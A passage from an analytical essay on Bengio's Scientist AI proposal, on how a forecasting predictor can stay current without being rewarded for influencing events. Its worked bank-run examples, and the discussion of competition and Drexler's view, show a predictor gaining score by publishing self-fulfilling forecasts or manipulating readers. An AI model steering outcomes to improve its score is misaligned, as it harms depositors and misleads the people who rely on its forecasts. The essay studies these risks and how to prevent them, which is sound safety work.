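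News of an event is useful only if the predictor can model how such events unfold. The design therefore assumes that causal laws don't change and that every future event shares its mechanism with some past event. What the predictor has learned about past depositors, for example, then applies to future ones.

Under the assumption of fixed laws, concept drift is mostly a shift into conditions that the old data barely covered. For example, phone banking changed bank runs by making withdrawals easier. The mechanism behind runs always included how easily people can withdraw money, but the old data contained little variation in it. A predictor that reads about phone banking in its context can adjust if its records contain something informative about easy withdrawals. Otherwise, P_n should spread its probability over several possible mechanisms and give a less certain forecast.

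The context can also help the predictor choose between mechanisms. Suppose it gives two mechanisms equal probability for banks with phone withdrawals. Under the first, bad news starts a run 2% of the time, and under the second, 20%. Its forecast is the average, 11%. The query then describes five recent cases of bad news, two of which led to runs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second mechanism rises to about 98%, and the forecast rises to nearly 20%.

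The exact posterior would give the same answer if those five cases were in the training data. Conditioning on D_n and then on new records is the same calculation as conditioning on both together, apart from anything the choice of records reveals. An ideal Scientist AI could therefore stay current without retraining, as long as each query contained everything relevant that had happened since the last run.

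Real predictors fall short of this for two reasons. The definitions allow only queries of limited length, which can't hold a year of world events. Q also only approximates P_n, and a neural network may not combine new evidence as Bayes' rule requires. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes earlier findings that language models violate even simple rules of probability, such as that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to one. Scientist AI's training penalizes these inconsistencies. If the penalty works well, the predictor should make better use of new context and need fewer new training runs.

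### Shorter runs and inherited parameters

Bengio and colleagues set no minimum time between runs, and they don't discuss what a developer in a hurry might do. The cases below apply their definitions to practices they leave open.

A developer could start a new run every day, or every hour, and fit a fresh predictor to the latest fixed dataset each time. This would preserve consequence-invariance, because each run still rewards only agreement with P_n, and later runs use released answers as ordinary records. Even a run lasting a single update would preserve it if that update treated the outcome as data to explain, rather than rewarding an old answer for its score.

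The accuracy argument assumes plenty of computation, so hourly runs may leave Q far from P_n. They also give the software less time to check new records. An audience member at Bengio's talk pointed out that someone could publish false reports to mislead the predictor. Contextualization helps because a false report enters only as evidence that somebody said it, but it doesn't protect against an attack on the contextualization software itself.

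The obvious way to save computation is to start each run from the previous run's parameters, as monthly updates of ordinary language models already do. This complies with the informal rule if every earlier run did, because it adds no reward for consequences. The formal condition on training also covers only the updates, not the starting point. But if the developer chose those parameters because their forecasts had done well in use, the new run inherits the results of that choice.

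### Choosing designs by their live record

A company could follow every rule within each training run and then develop whichever design has the best record with customers. Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariant training as having no feedback loop in which deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors. Choosing designs by their live record breaks that condition if the record covers events that their forecasts can influence. The company might still claim that the choice between designs falls outside the informal version of the rule, which names the objective, the update rule and the choice of saved version within a training process.

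The developer can instead use the same events safely by testing designs on a shared record. Suppose every bank in a group has the original bank's f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, and earlier predictors published a warning of 1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. In the first half 80% of the banks closed, and in the second half 50% did. The developer tells each new design which warning people read about a bank and asks for the probability that the bank closed.

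| Design | Brier score on its own live forecasts | Brier score on the shared record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Takes the published warning into account | 0.25 | 0.205 |

The design that always answers 1 has the best live score but ranks last on the shared record. The design that models depositors' behavior ranks first on that record because it answers 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other. This doesn't help it in live use, where it publishes the self-consistent forecast of 0.5.

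The shared record needs to include banks that received different warnings. If every bank in it had received a warning of 1, the design that always answers 1 would do better than the one that always answers 0.5, although the third design would still do best.

Developers could also safely compare live scores if they counted only events that forecasts can't affect. But a good record on weather is weak evidence about the quality of forecasts of bank runs, and customers and public tournaments will draw attention to live scores on all kinds of events.

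### What the safety theorem covers

The safety theorem concerns what happens before training finishes, when the predictor still differs from P_n. It calls a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with safety checks in place, would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

Bengio and colleagues divide predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training. C_bad limits how many times training can multiply that fraction. The theorem then says that, at every step of training,

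probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If one in a billion starting predictors were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common, the bound would be one in a million.

The argument depends on whether R_shell and C_bad are both small, and neither can be calculated in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a harm that occurs only if it misses 100 dangerous replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They describe this figure as illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C_bad to be modest because consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal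 towards dangerous predictors.

The theorem applies to one predictor trained on one fixed dataset. Each new dataset changes P_n, which changes the training loss and the set of predictors that count as dangerous. A developer who starts every run from fresh random parameters can add up the bounds for the separate runs. With 365 daily runs, the chance of ever producing a dangerous predictor is at most 365 times the largest single-run bound.

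Inherited parameters cause more trouble because the theorem assumes that training never reaches a predictor that had zero probability at the start. If a run starts from one saved set of parameters, only the predictor with those parameters has a nonzero probability at the start, so the first update that changes its answers breaks the assumption. The developer could restore the assumption by adding random noise to the parameters, or by treating every result the previous run might have produced as a possible starting point.

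Even then, the multipliers can compound. Suppose each run could make dangerous predictors 1.1 times as common within a band and, for simplicity, that the bands stayed the same. After 365 runs the combined multiplier would be about 10¹⁵. That wouldn't matter if R_shell were anywhere near 10^−20,000, but if R_shell were one in a billion, the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. The actual danger needn't grow this way, but ruling that out would take an argument about the whole sequence of runs.

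The data need a similar argument. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has curated the records to make the posterior cause harm, and they don't analyze such attacks. Over a sequence of training runs, earlier predictors help create the records used to train later ones. If an earlier predictor were dangerous, its answers might shape the next dataset, and a later predictor could inherit the problem even if it matched its own posterior perfectly. Old and new predictors may also be in use at the same time, and the theorem doesn't cover interactions between predictors.

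### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

The predictor doesn't decide what to publish. A separate program called the scaffold does this, following rules that people have written down and can audit. To find a self-consistent forecast, the scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

where do(Q̃(y | x) = q) means "suppose the system publishes q in answer to this question". The predictor says what would happen after each possible answer, and the scaffold looks for one that matches its own result. For the original bank, only 0.5 does.

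In the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would come true if published. The scaffold may choose 0.1 because the predictor estimates that publishing it would cause less harm. This choice is a deliberate attempt to influence events, which the design permits because the rule behind it is explicit and sits outside the trained network. If the developer tuned that rule to improve live Brier scores, the system would again be rewarded for influencing events, this time through the scaffold. The tuning would favour 0.1 and 0.9 equally over 0.6, because both make the outcome easier to predict.

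Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. If a regulator rescues every bank whose published risk of failure is at least 0.5 and all the others fail, the scaffold can only minimize the gap between the forecast and the result. It would publish 0.5 and the regulator would rescue the bank, leaving a gap of 0.5, the smallest possible.

The scaffold also includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold. The original bank has a 30% chance of closing if nobody reads a forecast and a 50% chance if people read a forecast of 50%, so releasing that forecast raises the log-odds of closure from −0.85 to 0. If bank closures count as harm and the threshold is 0.5, the guardrail withholds the forecast from the customer. The system may therefore decline most often to answer the questions on which forecasts have the most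 influence, even when its data is up to date.

Heitzig objects to letting the system choose between self-consistent forecasts at all. He describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if reported. By reporting one of them, the system decides something about her future, and her question gives it no basis for that decision.

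He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on all, part or none of it. If several sets qualify, the system reports the one contained in all the others, which a theorem about ordered collections guarantees exists.

For yes-or-no questions, Heitzig suggests answering with an interval of probabilities. The interval runs from the event's probability when readers get no information to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach from there. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the event's probability and the reaction to a range of forecasts always falls within the reactions to its individual values. For the original bank, the answer is "between 0.3 and 0.5". If depositors act on 0.3, the risk becomes 0.38, and if they act on 0.5, it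 stays at 0.5, so both results fall inside the interval.

This answer gives the bank's customers both the unread probability and the self-consistent one, but it can leave out possibilities that readers would want to know about. In Heitzig's start-up example, the chance of success without any information is 0.4, and repeated questioning lowers it to 0.1, so the smallest set omits 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast covers everything from 0.10 to 0.90, which represents the optimistic outcomes better but gives the founder very little information. People would still have to choose between the variants, though only once, in advance.

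Heitzig presents the method as a possible rule for the scaffold and notes that the current scaffold releases a single output. His sketch trains the internal predictor on realized outcomes, but Bengio and colleagues would allow such training only in a later run.

### Learning about influence without acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post about the 2025 proposal, argues that a system that can't act will fall behind systems that can, because good science involves seeking out information and laboratories that let their AI explore would have an advantage. The post adds, drawing on the theory of causal inference, that an observer who sees two things occur together can't tell which causes the other without making causal assumptions or intervening. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people usually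 describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

Bengio and colleagues answer the general form of this objection in their 2026 paper. The scaffold can search databases, run simulations or call other tools, and it passes the results to the predictor as context. The training data can also include experiments other people ran, so the predictor can learn from interventions without intervening itself. They accept that training the predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove.

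The objection is harder to answer for the predictor's own forecasts. Suppose a vendor publishes a closure probability of 0.2 for strong banks and 0.8 for weak ones, and they close 20% and 80% of the time. The warnings may have had no effect, or they may have caused many of the closures. More such records wouldn't settle the question, because weak banks always get the high forecast. Yet the scaffold needs an estimate of how depositors would react to a forecast of 0.5 for a weak bank, which nobody has published.

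Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. It is uncertain whether those results would apply to real depositors. Randomly withholding some real forecasts would provide better evidence, but customers would sometimes go without a forecast, as they already do with counterfactual oracles. Heitzig lists the same difficulty among his open questions, since we can only observe what happens after the report that the system actually makes.

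### What nobody has built yet

The contextualization software exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues also leave for future work the tests of whether the predictor understands factual statements as people intend them. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the hidden statements would drift during training. He suggested checking them against an ordinary language model's interpretations. If the predictor were retrained frequently, these checks would have to be repeated.

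A vendor that followed the full design also could not update its predictor by switching to a newer general-purpose language model. Bengio and colleagues say that a Scientist AI predictor should not start from a pre-trained language model, although they think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence. The vendor would have to pay for its own large training runs or depend on a supplier that did, which adds to the pressure to reuse old parameters.

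LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, calls it a mathematical framework and says the chance of producing a dangerous system is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". LawZero doesn't seem to have published experimental results for a complete predictor since then, though smaller studies may exist.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that could refute their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many predictors from independent starting points, group them by training loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim, although finding none wouldn't prove it. To test updating with the same method, researchers could retrain small predictors 50 times on growing datasets, each time starting from the previous parameters, and compare them with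 predictors of similar loss trained once from scratch on the final dataset.

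## Ways to stay current without rewarding influence

According to premise 4, the cheapest or best way to keep a predictor current is to train it on how its released answers turned out. The main reply is that developers can give the predictor fresh information without training it on those outcomes. At least four methods do this, and developers can combine them.

### Reading current documents

The quickest method is to keep the predictor frozen and give it current documents with each question. No training takes place, so no answer can earn a reward.

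Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, measured how much retrieved articles help GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, on questions about spring 2026. Its average Brier score improved from 0.801 without any articles to 0.702 with articles it had found itself. *ALPHABET* adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ordinary Brier score on yes-or-no questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found that retrieved news improved accuracy by 9 to 18% across a range of models, even though they withheld all articles from the month before each question's resolution date.

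The documents may include the predictor's own earlier forecasts. Suppose a frozen predictor starts from even odds and finds evidence that makes a bank's closure 60% likely, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A newspaper prints the forecast. The next day the predictor reads the article, mistakes the figure for another analyst's independent estimate, multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, and publishes 69%. The day after that, it reads the new figure and publishes 77%, though nothing about the bank has changed.

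Software can filter out articles that quote the predictor, but it can't remove the effect of its forecasts on market prices. Han and colleagues let their agents read betting markets such as Polymarket and note that similar systems usually do the same. If traders use a predictor's forecasts, the prices it reads will partly reflect its earlier forecasts.

### Retraining on records that include past forecasts

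When a predictor is retrained on a schedule, the right amount of old material to include depends on the subject. Li and colleagues found that repeating old text helped their models on general web pages and stable subjects such as NumPy documentation, but could hurt them on fast-changing subjects such as PyTorch. A bank-run forecaster might therefore need a larger share of recent text than a mathematics tutor.

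For events that forecasts can influence, the record should also include the predictor's released answers. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes a lender that predicts which borrowers will default. The lender charges more interest to borrowers who seem risky, which makes them more likely to default. If it later switches predictors, the interest rates change too, and a model trained on the old records no longer fits.

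One proposed remedy is to train a model that takes both the borrower's details and the lender's forecast as inputs. Training scores only the new model's estimate and does not reward the lender's forecast, as in the Scientist AI proposal.

The original bank, whose chance of closing is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, shows why this log matters. Suppose the vendor has always published 0.5. A model trained without the log learns that such banks close half the time. If the vendor then publishes 0.7, the chance of closure rises to 0.62, so the model's estimate is 12 percentage points too low. When reactions are proportional to the forecast, the extra squared error grows with the square of both the reaction's strength and the distance between the old and new forecasts.

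The log may still not show how people react to forecasts, because a predictor usually gives the same forecast whenever it sees the same evidence. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can work out the effect of forecasts from such a log. In their experiments with such logs, including the forecasts as an input made predictions about a newly deployed model less accurate.

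The most direct solution is to vary the published forecasts at random. Coarse forecasts can also help, because if a vendor publishes only "high risk" and "low risk", banks just either side of the cutoff are nearly identical but receive different warnings. A complicated predictor may help too. If a bank's underlying risk rises in a straight line with its cash shortage, but the published forecasts follow a curve, then a matching curve in the closure rate must come from the forecasts. The last two solutions assume that the effects of the bank's condition and of the forecast add together.

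Varying forecasts at random requires either many banks or larger errors. Suppose the vendor publishes either 0.45 or 0.55 for banks like the original. The closure rates will be 47% and 53%, and the vendor will need about 550 banks in each group for that gap to be twice its standard error. Publishing 0.3 or 0.7 would widen the gap to 24 points and require only about 33 banks in each group, but the forecasts it sold would be wrong by 8 points. For a lender, random forecasts would mean random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation doesn't currently permit. They tested their method on census data with simulated reactions, so it is unclear how well it would work with real readers.

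A model may also learn things from one group of readers that are wrong for everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and the wider population. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the app's records make its predictions look better than they are. The paper describes a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it, but also finds that retraining on the distorted records can improve the guarantees for those predictions.

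In medicine, scheduled retraining may also require regulatory approval. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues report that, when they wrote, the European Union required new approval for each updated risk score, while the United States allowed updates without another request.

### Training on questions already settled

New text gives a model facts, but not necessarily the skill to turn them into good probabilities. Developers can teach this skill with reinforcement learning on past events. For each event, they choose a date before the outcome, give the model only the evidence available by then, ask for a forecast, and score it against what happened.

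The model's practice forecasts can't change events that are already over. An earlier predictor's published warning may have helped cause one of those events, but this training doesn't reward any answer for helping to cause an event.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also separate the model being trained from the system that determines outcomes, which is a second, frozen language model. This second model reads later news and never sees the forecasts. Its mistakes add noise, but the model being trained can't earn a reward by influencing its judgement.

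The four main studies of this method differ in where their questions come from and how the model gets its evidence. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used 10,000 Polymarket questions and then added 100,000 automatically generated ones. Han and colleagues count both sets together as 110,000 Polymarket events. Each question came with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, with seven forecasts combined per question. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151.

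*Future-as-Label* used only 5,120 questions to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a version of Qwen3 seven times larger scored 0.211. But the test forecasts start in February 2025, and Qwen3 came out that April. Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3's developers give no cutoff date for its training data, so that data may include information about some of the test events.

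Chandak and colleagues built their training set from news instead of betting markets. Their software turned about 248,000 articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, usually a name or a place. They used these questions, plus 2,000 from Metaculus, to train OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters.

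In *ALPHABET*, the model searches for its own evidence during training and forecasts each event on several dates, which gave Ye and colleagues 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 settled Polymarket events. GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. To find the source of the improvement, they had the trained and untrained models forecast from the same fixed sets of articles.

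| Model making the forecast | Articles it read | Brier score (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | None | 0.801 |
| Untrained | Found by the untrained model | 0.702 |
| Trained | Found by the untrained model | 0.642 |
| Trained | Found by the trained model | 0.628 |

Reading articles improved the score the most, by 0.099. Training improved it by another 0.060 by making the model better at turning the same articles into probabilities, and by 0.014 by making it better at searching. A developer who trained a model on settled questions and let it read articles when answering would get all of these improvements without scoring any released answers.

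The benefits of training on preselected articles don't always carry over when a model has to search for information itself. When Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's training method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model scored 0.765 on the first set of questions, slightly worse than without training, though it improved on the second set. They suggest that a model trained on preselected articles gets no practice at searching. The trained model averaged 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

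### Leaked answers and overconfident forecasts

Training on settled questions works only if the evidence predates the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 settled questions. For 71% of them, at least one retrieved page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. A model's Brier score was 0.10 with strongly leaking pages and 0.24 with pages that had no leaks.

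Some pages leak later information because their owners update them after publication, and others because they display links to newer stories. Search rankings can leak it too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that a search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, prominently returns articles about conflict in the Middle East, even though the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict only in 2023.

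Questions can also reveal their own answers. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer word for word, and training on uncleaned questions made their model worse at forecasting. Choosing only settled questions can reveal answers in a less obvious way. For example, if a question asks whether a bank will close before December and is already settled in June, the answer must be yes.

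Chandak and colleagues use fixed monthly snapshots of news sites instead of a search engine, and leave out articles from the month before a question's resolution date. This makes the data less likely to leak the answer, but it also gives the model little practice with the very recent news its customers care about.

Training can also make forecasts too extreme. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several forecasts for each question and subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of scores within the group.

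Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model samples forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9. The forecast of 0.9 scores 0.04 above the average if the event happens and 0.16 below it otherwise. Weighted by their probabilities, these amounts cancel out, so training favours neither forecast, as it should, since both are 10 points off. After the division, the forecast of 0.9 gets +1 if the event happens and −1 otherwise. It gets +1 80% of the time, so training pushes the model towards it.

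In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. One answer gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, although the model's reasoning described this as only very unlikely. Ye and colleagues also found that the division made their model's forecasts too extreme, even though the model was about as good as before at picking the most likely outcome.

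Overconfidence can do more harm once people react to forecasts. If a model publishes a 90% chance of closure for the original bank instead of 50%, the actual chance rises to 74%, even though training never rewarded the model for affecting anyone. To an outsider, the forecast would look much like one from a predictor that had learned to steer events.

A model can also guess too rarely. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded theirs using only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Under their formula, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average. Adding a fixed bonus for correct answers reduced that share to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model still scores highest by reporting its true probabilities.

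### How current settled questions can be

Outcomes from last month are often available for training this month, but developers must avoid events that may already be in the underlying model's training data. The training questions for *ALPHABET*, for example, cover the seven months after the release of GLM-4.5-Air. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests creating more training questions from past events that a model recalls poorly and from invented alternative events.

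Training on forecasts from several dates before each event also reduces the number of events a developer needs. Ye and colleagues found that, compared with training on one date per event, this improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

It is uncertain how much the age of the questions matters. Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between training on questions in date order and in random order. If training mostly teaches general skills, such as weighing evidence and expressing the right level of confidence, slightly old questions should work nearly as well as new ones. But the questions in the study covered only 16 months, and Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether newer questions were more useful.

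### Live training where the answers can't matter

A developer can train on live events using forecasts that nobody outside training reads. With erasure events, these forecasts are answers to customers' own questions, so some customers lose an answer. A developer can avoid this by inventing extra questions, sealing the answers until the events resolve, and training on the scores. FutureWorld's daily loop could work this way if the developer kept its forecasts private.

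As with erasure, the developer must also keep answers to closely related questions private. The training questions would therefore concern banks that customers hadn't asked about, which might be smaller or safer than those they worry about. Even if the banks were alike, the predictor would learn only the unread probability. For the original bank, that is 30%, while the self-consistent probability is 50%.

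Alternatively, developers can train on published forecasts of events that those forecasts can't affect. Weather is the clearest example, but developers would need to check each question and not just its subject, because a storm warning can affect how many people get hurt even though it can't affect the storm.

Recent training data improves neural weather models only a little. In *GraphCast* (2022), a model trained on data from 1979 up to 2020 forecast the weather of 2021 better than a version trained on data up to 2017, but the older version was still competitive with a leading conventional system. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) found that a GraphCast model trained on data up to 2017 lost only a few percent of its accuracy by 2022.

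*UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) reports no significant trend between 1980 and 2023 in the error of GraphCast's two-day forecasts for one standard measure of the atmosphere. This is weaker evidence, because the model had trained on most of those years. Still, frozen weather models seem to lose accuracy slowly, so weather forecasting, where live training is safest, doesn't need it much.

For a general predictor, the value of live weather questions depends on whether the skills it learns carry over to other subjects. There is some evidence that they do, since training on news questions improved OpenForecaster's calibration on general tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. But Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions didn't improve performance on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. Forecasting temperatures might teach a model suitable caution,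 but it can't teach it how depositors respond to a warning.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Delay | Main costs | Accuracy | Remaining influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading current documents | Minutes | Searches for every answer | Large gain from new facts, but the model may interpret them in outdated ways | No reward, but old forecasts can return through news and prices |
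| Retraining on dated records with released forecasts | Weeks or months | Large training runs, and random variation in forecasts to measure reactions | Newer knowledge and, with enough variation, an estimate of reactions | Old forecasts affect outcome labels but get no credit |
| Training on settled questions | Until events resolve, plus a training run | Strict dating of evidence, and new questions for each new underlying model | Better probabilities from the same evidence | Old forecasts may affect labels, but the model in training can't |
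| Live training on unreleased forecasts or unaffectable events | A day for weather, months for many other events | Forecasts that nobody buys, or questions customers may not care about | Good for events that don't react, uncertain for others | None, if related answers also stay private |

For most questions, a developer could keep a predictor current by letting it read recent information when it answers, retraining it occasionally, and having it practice on questions that are already settled. This would cover sports results, court decisions that judges reach without looking at forecasts, and prices in markets too large for the predictor's customers to move. For such questions, training on the scores of released answers would mainly save the developer the trouble of setting up separate training questions.

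### When the useful data are the reactions

None of the four methods works well for events that change quickly and react strongly to forecasts. Suppose a new phone app spreads warnings among depositors, so that the original bank's formula changes from 0.2 + 0.6p to 0.2 + 0.7p. The self-consistent forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The bank's risk when nobody reads a forecast might still be 30%, and then sealed forecasts would show no change. Questions settled before the app existed reflect the old reaction. News articles may describe the app, but a frozen model would have to guess how much the app has strengthened the reaction.

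Each entry in the vendor's log of published forecasts and closures provides only a little of the missing information. Even if the vendor published 0.3 or 0.7 at random, it would need about 2,400 resolved forecasts to estimate the strength of depositors' reaction with a standard error of 0.05, barely enough to detect a change of 0.1. Few banks are ever in that much danger, and depositors might change their behaviour again before the vendor had enough data.

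Ordinary retraining can adjust for the reaction without measuring it separately. After the app appears, a published forecast of 0.5 leads to closures 55% of the time, so the retrained predictor publishes 0.55, then 0.585, and gradually approaches 0.67. But each round removes only 30% of the remaining error, and the developer has to wait for new events to resolve each time.

Premise 4 is most plausible here, because reinforcement learning on released answers would train the model directly on depositors' reactions. But this training would have to wait for the same events and use the same log. A developer can also use reinforcement learning on that log without rewarding influence. The developer tells the model which forecast depositors read and asks it, after the fact, how likely the closure was. The sampled answers then come too late to affect anyone.

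Training on outcomes by gradient would add a reward for exploiting the reaction to a forecast. Under the new formula, the accurate forecast of 0.67 has an expected Brier score of 0.22. A forecast of 1 makes the bank 90% likely to close, which gives it a better expected score of 0.10. A customer who compared two vendors by their published scores would choose the one whose predictor had learned to publish 1.

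## Whether developers would keep to the safer ways of updating

If customers compare vendors by their published Brier scores, a vendor can lose business by refusing to reward its predictor for influencing outcomes. According to Premise 5, developers will give in to this pressure and train on the scores of released answers. Safer methods make the pressure easier to resist, but whether companies would resist it depends on their customers, their rivals and whoever can check on them.

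### Why competition might win

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, distinguishes tool AIs, which only supply information, from agent AIs, which act by themselves. Gwern expects agents to replace tools because agents are worth more to customers and learn better.

The commercial argument starts with the fact that people are slow. If a person overseeing an automated trading system takes up half the time of each decision, the firm can at most double the system's speed without removing that person. Customers also want results more than information. A trader, for example, would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which stock to buy.

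The argument about learning is that a system that can act can also choose its own data. For example, experimenters who check their results as they arrive can often stop with a fraction of the data that a fixed plan would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to just answer questions. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

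Similar reasoning applies to a developer who is willing to train on released answers. That developer can still use current documents, scheduled retraining and settled questions, so having another option can't worsen the best score it can achieve. Training on released answers may improve that score, partly by teaching the predictor how readers react and partly by rewarding it for steering them. Gwern cites YouTube as a commercial precedent, because it replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Cursor's coding assistants, which learn from users' reactions, are a more recent example.

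Other writers expect the same pressure. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts that people will do everything they can to undo restrictions that keep AI systems "mere tools". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a simpler explanation, which is that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

But a company can sell an agent without changing how it trains the predictor inside. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even though the predictor isn't. A trading firm could connect a frozen predictor to a program that places an order whenever the forecast differs enough from the market price. This removes the slow human without rewarding any forecast for its effects. A developer could also write a rule for varying published forecasts, which would provide some of the data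 that Gwern's agent would collect. Gwern's argument supports premise 5 only if companies also train the predictor on the resulting scores or profits.

How much developers would gain from training for influence depends on what they sell. Suppose 2% of a general vendor's questions concern events that readers can influence as strongly as they influence the original bank. Training for influence would improve the Brier score on those questions from 0.25 to 0.20, but the vendor's overall average by only 0.001. In *ALPHABET*, training on settled questions improved forecasts made from the same articles by about 0.03 on this scale, thirty times as much. A vendor that sold only bank warnings would gain the full 0.05. Specialists whose customers can influence the events they ask about would therefore be the most tempted.

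### Drexler's reply

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubts that competition forces people to hand over control. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each developed for a bounded task. He expects AI systems to take direct control where speed decides who wins, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. But people making high-level decisions usually have time to think, and a system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. People choosing among those options would still want a predictor that only estimates what each would lead to.

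Drexler also explains how to train an adviser without rewarding it for manipulating its clients. Suppose 70% of banks survive if they adopt a rescue plan and 40% survive if they don't. If half of them adopt it, 55% survive overall. An adviser that exaggerates the plan's benefits might persuade 90% to adopt it, raising overall survival to 67%, so rewarding overall survival rewards exaggeration. If the developer instead scores the advice only on the banks that follow it, the score is 70% either way, provided the banks won over by exaggeration are like the others, and the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

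This solution doesn't work for forecasts that change events. Even if the developer scored only forecasts that depositors read and believed, a forecast of 1 for the original bank would still score higher than the accurate 0.5. Drexler's method removes the reward for getting people to accept advice, but a forecaster can still gain from what people do after they accept it.

Predictors aren't frozen in his model either. He expects widely used services to learn centrally from their successes, their failures and how people respond to them, and he considers this an advantage. This doesn't settle whether the developer would treat those results as data to explain or as scores for the answers that helped cause them.

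Drexler also concedes much of the competitive argument. If developers measure success by demand for their systems' outputs, he expects competition to favour appealing messages over valuable ones, as it already does in the news. Unless something effectively counters that pressure, he thinks the winning systems will often be ones that strongly manipulate human choices. He and Gwern therefore disagree less about markets for released forecasts than they do about AI in general.

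### Which customers need fresh answers most

Traders urgently need current forecasts, and many of the outcomes are soon known, so a vendor can collect a large log of scored answers. Training on that log doesn't reward the model for influencing events if customers' trades are too small to affect them. It could reward influence in a small market or during a bank run.

Some traders might even prefer a predictor that steers events. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the original bank closes, and initially costs $30 because the bank has a 30% chance of closing when nobody has read a forecast. A hedge fund receives the forecast shortly before depositors do and buys at $30. A higher forecast frightens more depositors, which makes the bank more likely to close. If the vendor publishes a forecast of 0.5, the contract is worth $50 on average, and the fund gains $20. If the vendor publishes 1, the contract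 is worth $80 on average, and the fund gains $50. A later customer who believed the forecast of 1 and paid $100 would lose $20 on average, so later buyers have a reason to want accurate forecasts.

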